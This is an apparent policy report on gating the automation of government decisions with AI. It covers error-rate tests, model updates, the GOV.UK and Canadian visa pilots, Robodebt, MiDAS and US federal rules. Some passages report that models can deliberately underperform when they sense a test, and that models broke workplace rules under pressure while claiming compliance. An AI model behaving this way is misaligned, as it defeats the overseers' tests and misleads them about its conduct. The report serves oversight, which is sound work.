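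If all six of its errors were serious, this system would still have a lower error rate than the officials but would exceed a limit of one in 1,000. Rejecting it would leave electricians' customers with the officials' higher error rate. But "no worse than staff" is a poor standard in an office where staff are overworked or badly trained, because it lets a department make a temporary failure permanent. A system could also meet that standard by doing better than staff on average while doing worse for applicants who trained abroad.

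For simple renewals, comparing the system with officials seems the better test for automation, provided that the officials worked under normal conditions and the office also compares results for each large group. A fixed limit on serious errors is still useful, but it should apply to the whole service. If officials and the system both exceed it, keeping the officials won't solve the problem.

### When a team works towards the test

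When permission depends on a number, the people who want it have a reason to improve that number by any means available. The licensing team could lower its error rate by sending more files to officials, which reduces coverage but may be sensible. It could also reclassify some serious errors as minor, or take its sample from a quiet month.

Repeated attempts are harder to notice, because the report that reaches the head of licensing may describe only the last one. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test by luck. If the team tests it ten times, each time with a fresh sample and small changes that don't affect accuracy, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

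The same problem arises when a team tests several confidence thresholds at once and keeps the best one. Cho and Sun (2026) correct for it in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, which studies a system where one AI model answers questions about financial reports and another scores each answer. Experts mark a sample of the answers the system would release. Because there are many candidate rules for releasing answers, each rule has to pass a stricter test. A simple version of this correction would raise the licensing office's requirement from 2,995 clean cases to 5,296 for each of ten thresholds.

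As the experts marked more answers, the share the system could release without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with no change to the models. About 1.20% of released answers were wrong, below the 5% limit. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded that limit or released at most 1.30% of answers. Better evidence can therefore justify more automation without a better model, though people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

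A supplier can also tune a system to the test files. Kaur distinguishes a system that is safe from one that has "learned to pass", and notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being tested. The office can keep its final test files from the team and the supplier, have someone outside the project draw them at random, and use them for only one decision. It should also publish every attempt. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds a rule against dropping a failing test case to make a new version pass.

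### When the model, the prompt or the law changes

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the models and the rules for running them stay fixed. Suppliers often replace models, and even a better model can fail on cases that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found such failures across model updates. On one coding test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, was best at predicting which answers would become wrong. The models were small and did not use step-by-step reasoning modes, so larger ones may have fewer of these failures.

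The losses from changing a model depend on the size of the change and the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge search results. Major overhauls caused severe losses, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made 2.3% of judgements worse with one prompt. Another prompt produced much higher loss rates for nearly all the model families tested. Even 2.3% would be 23 times the licensing office's limit for serious errors.

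Asking the new model whether it will follow the rules doesn't help. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same instructions and then pressed them to break workplace rules. Their answers indicated strong compliance in every run, but they complied in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Two of the three swaps between models changed compliance measurably, by 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points.

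The office may not know that its model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs with GPT-4o in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June, although the model's version label was the same. It concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. An unannounced update could also explain this result, but models vary from run to run, so a single failure is weak evidence.

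The licensing office could guard against this by rerunning 100 old files with known answers every morning. If an update broke 2.3% of cases, this check would have about a 90% chance of catching it that day. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and a set of new ones, and measuring the share of outcomes that change. If 60 of 5,000 outcomes change, staff can concentrate on those 60 files. The new cases are needed because the old ones may not include whatever the new model gets wrong.

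*Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent whenever its model version changed, until it passed a new test, with no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. In the licensing office, suspension would send 240 simple renewals a day back to officials, who would need 40 hours to process them. Returning the agent to the approval stage would take one official eight hours a day, so it is a more realistic precaution for routine updates.

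A less drastic approach is to match the review to the change. The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), an Urban Institute guide for American state and local agencies, covers types of change and their review path as part of governance. The table applies the idea to the licensing office.

| Change | Evidence the office can keep | What to do before the system acts alone |
|---|---|---|
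| An insurer redesigns its certificate | Results for other insurers | Send that insurer's customers to officials until the new design passes a test |
| Staff edit the prompt | Old files with known answers | Rerun them, inspect every changed outcome and test some new files |
| The supplier replaces the model | Old files and officials' error rate | Return to the approval stage, rerun the old files and shadow run on new ones |
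| Parliament raises the minimum insurance cover | Evidence that the system reads certificates correctly | Correct the answers to affected old files, then retest decisions |
| The office lets the system change addresses | Evidence about renewals only | Treat the new action as a separate task with its own gate |

A change in the law is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. If the minimum cover doubles, a system that applies the old rule will still match all of last year's answers. The Australian Government requires agencies to monitor AI agents continuously and suggests watching for changes in their constraints and authorisations. To do this, an office could have its lawyers tell the system's owner before any relevant rule takes effect.

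### Agencies with too few cases

A town that renews 600 licences a year would need five years to collect 2,995 cases and 50 years to collect 29,956. If it changes models every year and has to restart the count each time, it can never pass either gate on its own data. A year without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate was below about 1 in 200. The large licensing office has the same difficulty with unusual work. If it receives 300 applications a year from electricians with open complaints, it would need ten years to test a limit of 1 in 1,000.

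Ten towns of the same size could collect 2,995 cases in six months by pooling their results. They would need the same model, prompt, rules and permissions, and the same definition of a serious error. But pooling can hide a local fault. If the system gets 1% of one town's cases wrong and makes no mistakes in the other nine, the pooled error rate is 0.1%.

A system that works the same way in every town can still have different error rates, because towns have different mixes of cases. Suppose it gets 0.1% of domestic certificates wrong and 2% of foreign ones. Its error rate is about 0.12% in a pool where 1% of certificates are foreign, but 0.29% in a town where 10% are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to reweight test results to match the cases a system will handle. A town could do this if the pool reported results by type of certificate. The town should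 also check 299 of its own files, which is enough to rule out a local error rate of 1 in 100 if it finds no errors.

Random audits can add to the evidence after launch. In the large office, 12 rechecks a day come to 3,000 a year. If none finds a serious error, that is just enough to support a claim of fewer than one serious error in 1,000. The audits would also give some warning of a sudden fault. If the error rate jumped to 2%, staff would have a 91% chance of finding at least one error within ten working days, by which time the system would have wrongly renewed about 48 licences.

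Choi and colleagues found that auditors can estimate a model's accuracy more precisely from a small sample by grouping answers according to the model's stated confidence, even if that confidence is unreliable. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, compared with 4.56 when they took equal numbers from every group. Both errors are far too large to test a limit of one in 1,000. Using a second AI model as the checker rarely helped, because people still had to measure the second model's mistakes. This approach needed fewer human checks than a direct audit in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark.

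A small agency can sometimes learn more from difficult cases than from random ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a test exposes a fault in 90% of attempts on a risky system but only 10% on an acceptable one. A single attempt that finds no fault provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. The town could try 20 forged or confusing certificates before launch. This would test for faults staff can already imagine, but it wouldn't measure the error rate in everyday work.

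The town could also reduce what it has to prove by using AI only to read certificates, or by having officials keep approving every renewal, which would take 20 hours a year at two minutes each. Cressman advises teams that can't meet every goal to record what they can't address and why, and to plan how to close the gaps. The town's record should state that even if staff find no serious errors in a year, the town's own data can't show that the error rate is below about 1 in 200, so that whoever signs the approval knows what risk they are accepting.

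## What staged government pilots have measured

An office with too few cases to test a system properly might learn from larger governments that have moved in stages. Britain, Singapore and Canada have all described programmes that started small and then grew. The early stages found faults, but mostly ones that users or staff could see. In Canada, a less visible fault went undetected until an outside auditor found it, and by then the immigration department had begun extending similar tools to other applicants.

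| Programme | Reported scale | Furthest stage | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | 10,136 users in one public pilot, 641 in the next | Advisory | The agency that built it |
| GOV.UK employment assistant | None given at its announcement | Advisory, as announced | The announcement has no measurements |
| GovTech's coding assistants, Singapore | Not given | Bounded automated action, inside a sandbox | The agency, without figures |
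| Canada's visitor visa and family tools | Over 7 million applications, including similar tools | Bounded automated action on one step, eligibility | The department; an independent auditor examined one family tool |
| Canada's electronic travel authorisation | Not given | Bounded automated action on whole approvals | Exempt from the usual impact assessment |

No language model in these programmes decided a member of the public's case. The British assistants use language models but only give advice, while the Canadian systems that grant approvals follow fixed rules. None of the results below comes from a trial that gave the AI to one group and the ordinary service to a similar group.

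### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK is the British government's main website, and GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the guidance published there. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, first tried Chat on a few people internally and then on about 1,000 users, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. In that trial, in late 2023, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But GDS wrote in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers weren't as accurate as it wanted for GOV.UK. Lord Vallance, answering for the science department, told Parliament that they had been accurate 80% of the time.

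The Government Digital Service (GDS) changed the system and planned another pilot, though it could have used the survey results to justify a launch. It had also found that some users thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, or thought they would notice any mistake themselves. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes a new introduction that warns users the AI can present false information confidently. Tests on old questions would have missed this problem because they don't measure what users believe about the answers.

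Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of the two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. Chat sometimes failed to answer ambiguous questions, so GDS had it ask users to clarify. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. By March 2026, Chat was answering 88% of the questions within its scope, and its accuracy had risen to 90%, from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark. The 76% differs from the minister's 80%, perhaps because they come from different sets of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

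GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers covered only part of a question. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions Chat answers, then out of 1,000 questions within its scope, 792 would get an accurate answer, 88 an inaccurate one and 120 none. GDS doesn't report how many inaccurate answers could have cost someone money or made them miss a deadline. It reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. Even if none had contained a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1 in 450.

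The pilots also don't show that users became more satisfied as accuracy improved. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, about the same as in 2023. GDS lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so these percentages would be 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the true share who found Chat useful could be between about 59% and 84%.

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) judged its own results and felt "confident" enough to widen access to Chat. It released Chat to app users in May, after what *GOV.UK Chat launches* (GDS, 2026) calls a period of careful testing. The March findings don't give a minimum accuracy that Chat had to reach before GDS widened access. GDS also timed volunteers using Chat for set tasks, but it doesn't describe a similar group doing those tasks with the ordinary website.

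The stages caught common faults, as intended. The Government Digital Service (GDS) found low accuracy, overconfident users and unanswered questions while Chat had thousands of users at most, and it made changes each time. To find rarer faults, GDS relies partly on automated monitoring of live conversations, which flags possible problems for people to review, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Chat still only gives advice, although no official reads an answer before the user does.

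### The GOV.UK employment assistant

A second British assistant is meant to do more than answer questions. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the UK's science department had chosen the company to help build and pilot an agent for GOV.UK, starting with job seekers. The agent would give career advice, help people find training and direct them to the right services. It would also remember earlier conversations unless the user opted out. The announced role is still advisory, because it doesn't include deciding claims or changing official records.

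The project follows "Scan, Pilot, Scale", the British government's approach of finding promising uses of AI, testing them and expanding the ones that work. Anthropic describes this as a way to test and learn before a wider rollout, but doesn't say what result would move the assistant beyond the pilot. The announcement is a supplier's account of its plans, so it isn't evidence of how well the assistant works.

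The boundary between piloting and scaling also seems blurred in practice. In its August 2025 progress log, the Government Digital Service (GDS) lists tools for finding and understanding GOV.UK content among the projects "now being scaled more widely". If that includes Chat, as seems likely, GDS described Chat as scaling seven months before publishing the findings from the public pilots.

### GovTech's coding assistants

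Singapore's GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has allowed AI agents to act, but only on software. According to IMDA, GovTech introduced two coding assistants in October 2025, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which can write code and run commands on a developer's computer.

Before the rollout, GovTech tested the agents for common failures and attacks. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, and only on systems that weren't critical and held less sensitive data. GovTech also barred the agents from using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved connections, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase, just beginning in May 2026, opens the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. GovTech will also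 allow outside connections gradually, starting with the design tool Figma.

In the first phase, developers ran into practical problems, such as faulty network settings and a setup process so complex that it discouraged them. They also got too many approval requests, so GovTech let them run the agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where the agents can carry out some commands without asking. This moved part of the work from the approval stage to bounded automated action.

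GovTech justifies that change by the burden on the people approving commands, not by a low error rate. This may have been sensible, since tired approvers catch little and a sandbox limits the damage. But the case study doesn't report the number of users, the error rate, how many commands developers rejected or who approved the second phase. An office could copy GovTech's order of expansion, starting with its own staff and low-risk systems, but couldn't tell from this case how reliable an agent should be before approvals stop.

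### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's visitor visa system has a much longer record and affects members of the public directly. An officer must decide whether an applicant is *eligible*, which includes being likely to leave Canada on time, and *admissible*, which mainly concerns security, crime and health. In 2017, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) piloted automated approval of low-risk online applications from China, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. IRCC began using the system for China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026).

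According to *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), rules written by experienced officers first send complex applications, such as one for a child travelling alone, to an officer. A decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions learned from past applications, then sorts the rest into three tiers. The system approves the eligibility of Tier 1, the simplest cases, and officers decide eligibility for the other two tiers. Officers then check everyone's admissibility and make the final decision. In Tier 1 cases, IRCC tells them not to reconsider eligibility unless they come across something that affects it.

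The system therefore takes limited automated action on one step of the decision. It can't refuse anyone, and the visa still depends on an officer's decision.

IRCC kept checking this step after the system had started to act. Every day it gave officers 10% of the Tier 1 applications to assess in full, without telling them that the system had already approved those applicants' eligibility. It aimed for 99% agreement between the officers and the system, and met that target from the launch until 19 February 2020. Few of the gates described earlier require continued blind checks on live cases against a numerical target.

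The 99% agreement rate is good, but it means officers would have decided up to 1,000 of every 100,000 Tier 1 cases differently, and they would have seen only about 100 of those in the daily check. Some of the disagreements would be officers' mistakes, so it would help to know how often two officers agree on the same file. Agreement could also be lower for a small group of applicants without changing the overall rate much. The result covers only China and India, so it is weak evidence about the model that IRCC introduced for the rest of the world in 2022.

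The 99% is also the department's own figure, which Nalbandian reports but didn't test. IRCC's own *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system assesses the eligibility of simple applications 87% faster. The 87% covers only that step, and applicants spend much of their time waiting in a queue.

### Who approved the visa system

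Before the launch, the National Research Council, a federal body, reviewed the method and called it "excellent". A director general at IRCC then approved the officers' rules and became the official decision-maker for every eligibility approval the system issued, which gave the gate a named authority. Nalbandian objects that the council's review amounted to the government assessing itself, and questions why someone so far from individual cases should be accountable for them.

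IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) dates the published impact assessment to 21 January 2022, nearly four years after the launch and three days before IRCC (2022) announced the expansion to all visitor visa applications from abroad. Canada's directive on automated decisions didn't exist in 2018 and served only as a guide for systems already running. The research council's 2018 review appears alongside the assessment, but IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) notes that the review doesn't cover everything the later directive raises.

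*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines both documents. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". It lists tests for bias, but many of the supporting documents aren't public. The research council had suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because people could understand it. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it made the approvals easier to explain and check.

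### The lawyers' objections

Immigration lawyers mostly worry about the applications the system doesn't approve. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said that officers who receive a file flagged as high-risk are more likely to look for reasons to refuse it. She cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, said that applicants usually can't find out how the system sorted their file and can't formally challenge it.

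Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, argues in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) that if sorting an application leads an officer to a different result, the system has in effect made a recommendation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) replies that its tools never recommend refusal. According to the impact assessment, officers don't see the system's analysis or know its rules.

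But when officers have to assess a person's eligibility, they can probably guess that the system may not have approved it. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which suggests that the department recognises the risk. The daily blind check helps a little, because some of the files that officers assess in full are ones the system approved.

Nobody has published evidence that settles this dispute. The lawyers mainly see clients who were refused or delayed, and officers would refuse some applicants even without the system. Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 Reddit posts in which applicants compared bank balances and waiting times to work out what officers wanted. About 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. The collected posts are good evidence that applicants don't understand the process, but they can't show whether the sorting changed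 anyone's result. Some lawyers welcome the technology. Mario Bellissimo said in Daily Hive's *Canada is using AI to speed up immigration applications* that it had cut processing times and let officers concentrate on harder cases. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that using AI to process applications isn't unfair in itself.

### What an independent audit found

The best independent evidence concerns a related tool that IRCC launched in April 2021 for people in Canada whose spouse or partner is sponsoring them for permanent residence. The tool approves eligibility in simple cases and sends the rest to officers, who still make the final decision on every application. IRCC planned for officers to spend the time saved on harder cases, so that applicants with simple and harder cases would wait about the same time.

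The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had completed the required assessments of its automated eligibility tool, including a peer review, and had a plan for checking that the tool made the same decisions as officers. But after launching the tool, IRCC didn't monitor whether waiting times had fallen for everyone. In 2022, applications with an automated eligibility approval took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5 months. The tool sent nearly all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision.

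Complex applications would probably have taken longer even without the tool, so the gap of nearly two months doesn't measure its effect. The auditor accepted that conditions in some countries could make files more complex, but found that IRCC hadn't examined how much of the delay this explained. IRCC knew that manual cases were taking longer and had no plan to reduce the difference.

Checking the accuracy of approvals could not have revealed this problem, because the people affected were the ones the tool hadn't approved. The licensing office could repeat the mistake if it automated 60,000 simple renewals and then moved the officials to other work. The system might make almost no errors while the other 40,000 electricians waited longer than before. The office should therefore measure waiting times for both groups before and after each expansion.

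IRCC had already begun using similar tools in other programmes by December 2022, ten months before the auditor reported. IRCC agreed to examine the differences and move staff where necessary, but the audit office told Parliament on 5 December 2023 that this shift "had not yet taken place", according to openparliament.ca (2023). In May 2024 IRCC extended the approach to spouses and partners applying from abroad. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

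### Systems that approve the whole application

Some Canadian systems go further and approve an application without an officer. Most visitors who don't need a visa must get an electronic travel authorisation before they fly to Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that the system for these applications can approve a visitor's eligibility and admissibility and make the final decision. A second system did the same for some people who applied under an emergency measure for Ukrainians. Both systems follow rules written by officers and use no machine learning.

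The Ukrainian measure and the travel authorisation system are clear cases of limited automated action in permits. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) completed an impact assessment for the Ukrainian measure, but the travel authorisation system didn't need one because it was older than the requirement. Canada has therefore formally assessed its visitor visa system, where an officer makes the final decision, but not its travel authorisation system, which can approve travel by itself.

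A newer tool for assessing applications from foreign students who want to extend their stay works more like the visitor visa system. Immigration News Canada reports that the tool can approve a student's eligibility but can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC trained it only on data from 2024 onwards, because the rules for international students had just changed.

### How a pilot could include a comparison group

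IRCC already has part of what it needs for a fair comparison, because the 10% of Tier 1 applications it sends to officers are a random sample and should resemble the other 90%. IRCC could compare how long the two groups wait for a visa and how many people in each later overstay. Officers and the system agree on about 99% of these cases, so any difference in overstaying would be small, and IRCC would need many applications to detect it.

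This wouldn't show how automation affects people with harder applications. To measure that, IRCC could introduce a new tool in some offices a few months before others, in random order, and compare the waiting times for cases that officers handle. To test the lawyers' concern, it could mix a random sample of Tier 3 applications into the Tier 2 queue and see whether officers refused fewer of them. GDS could give Chat to a random half of new app users first, then compare how many people in each half phoned a call centre or made a mistake on a form.

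## Whether gates hold under pressure to expand

Even a pilot with a good comparison group protects nobody if officials expand the system regardless of the results. Two government systems from the 2010s, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people through faults that a simple check could have exposed. Both followed fixed rules and had little in common with today's AI agents, but the same pressures, such as savings a government has already promised, could lead officials to move an AI system through a gate before it is ready.

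### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually has only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. If the employer's record covers the full year, averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights without work. It would bill her for A$2,600 and could add a 10% penalty of A$260, though she owes nothing.

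The government had used the same tax records for years, but only to choose cases for review. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment seemed most likely. They contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services treated the tax record as enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

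By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017).

### What Australian officials already knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the version for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. Cabinet's spending committee approved the plan that month, and the government announced a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

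In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, about 470,000 of the 783,000 assessments planned for 2016–17 would have gone ahead without any contact from the person concerned. In December 2015, before the online system existed, the government extended the scheme to two more years of past earnings. It fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens with users.

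The scheme also recovered only A$24 million in its first six months, against a target of A$300 million for the year, according to The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017).

After public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017. The Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that it was operating within the law, so the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared four other people. Averaging continued until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it broke the law.

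When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to refund it. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A gate requiring legal approval from outside the two departments could have stopped Robodebt in 2015, provided the lawyers saw the real proposal. The department could also have exposed the faulty arithmetic by applying averaging to files its officers had already reviewed and comparing the results with the debts they had found. Those files would have made the method look more accurate than it was, because officers had picked cases where an overpayment was likely, but false debts for people with irregular work would probably still have stood out. Officials already had written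 advice about the legal risk and went ahead.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. Claimants who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud that no official had reviewed. People who sued said MiDAS also spread a worker's pay evenly across the weeks of a quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a US$1,000 discrepancy could become a US$5,000 bill before interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

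The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed the ones it had made. In an early batch of 22,427, 93% were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 and found that about 85%, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but a 44% error rate is far too high for fraud accusations, whether staff or software makes them.

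The agency refunded about US$21 million. Michigan settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay US$20 million to end a class action.

Rechecking 20 randomly chosen MiDAS findings would have been enough to reveal the problem, because about 17 would probably have been wrong. If each took an hour, one official could have done it in half a week. What officials knew before the launch is less clear than in Australia, because Michigan held no inquiry on the scale of the Royal Commission. But the agency kept issuing automated findings for nearly two years while people contested them, and a monthly recheck would have shown the agency why they were doing so.

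### The American rule for high-impact AI

Most of the US federal government now has a gate for AI, set out in a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memorandum defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can meet this definition even if a person oversees it. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for certain uses, including hiring, detecting benefit fraud and deciding who remains eligible for benefits.

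For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who didn't work on the system review it, and get a signature from the person accepting the risk
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
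- let users and the public give feedback

The agency must also have a plan to stop using a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop using it if the agency can't properly reduce the risk. OMB doesn't define an appropriate level, so the agency sets its own. The memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a system like Robodebt and probably wouldn't cover MiDAS.

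An agency can also keep using AI in a sensitive area without meeting all the requirements. The table shows three ways to do so.

| Route | Who decides | When the agency must renew it | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | No set date | 110 uses in the 2025 inventories |
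| Run the system as a pilot | The Chief AI Officer | No set date, though the pilot must be limited in scale and duration | A licence plate tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement |
| Waive a requirement | The Chief AI Officer | Every year | A document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |

Exempting pilots is sensible because a full assessment could cost more than a two-week trial with volunteers. Waivers are sensible too, since they are available when a safeguard would increase the overall risk. But OMB also makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the person who certifies pilots and grants waivers has a reason to want more of both. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that the pilot exemption was new and that the standard for waivers was looser than in the Biden administration's version.

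### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI. The earlier memo had set a similar deadline, requiring them to adopt safeguards by 1 December 2024 unless they had an extension or a waiver, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024).

Agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, 445 of them high-impact, and few of those seemed ready. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the safeguard was missing. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445, but this count needs even more caution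 because agencies have to report safeguards only for systems in full use.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that its reporters contacted in April. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard sections for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the requirements. But the Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met every requirement, and five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The new label may well have been correct, since Copilot is an office assistant.

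Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved its licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted the entries about its safeguards without giving a reason. The agency also retired a system, in use since 2019, that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted that decision, but the inventory doesn't show that it did.

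OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of every active waiver by the April deadline. FedScoop describes only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of the Los Alamos search tool, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. That count is a minimum, because Langevin lists existing waivers at Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as undisclosed.

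A low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements, because an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to choose a waiver. It would have to send the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. If it instead decides that the system isn't high-impact, that decision can stand indefinitely.

### How advice becomes a decision without a gate

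Many of the relabelled systems are exempt because an official supposedly makes the real decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. OPM reasoned that a decision has its own justification if an official independently reviews the evidence and logic before adopting the AI's work, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool's summaries and recommendations could still strongly influence who gets hired.

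OPM's standard is reasonable when officials actually review the evidence. But once an agency classes a tool as not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to monitor it, so the agency may never find out if the independent review stops.

The review can weaken without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose the licensing office is at the approval stage, and officials spend two minutes on each of 100,000 proposals. The system gets 2,000 of them (2%) wrong, and officials catch 90% of those errors, so 200 get through. Then half the officials leave and the office doesn't replace them. The rest have one minute per proposal and catch only 45% of the errors, so 1,100 get through. The software and its permissions haven't changed, and the office still records an official's approval for every proposal.

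Human review weakens further as it becomes routine. Officials who rarely find a mistake start to open only the files that look odd, and automation bias can become normal practice. A manager adds a button that approves 50 proposals at once. New recruits learn to approve proposals but never learn to decide a case from the documents. Each change seems like ordinary office management, so nobody reports it to the person in charge of the AI gate.

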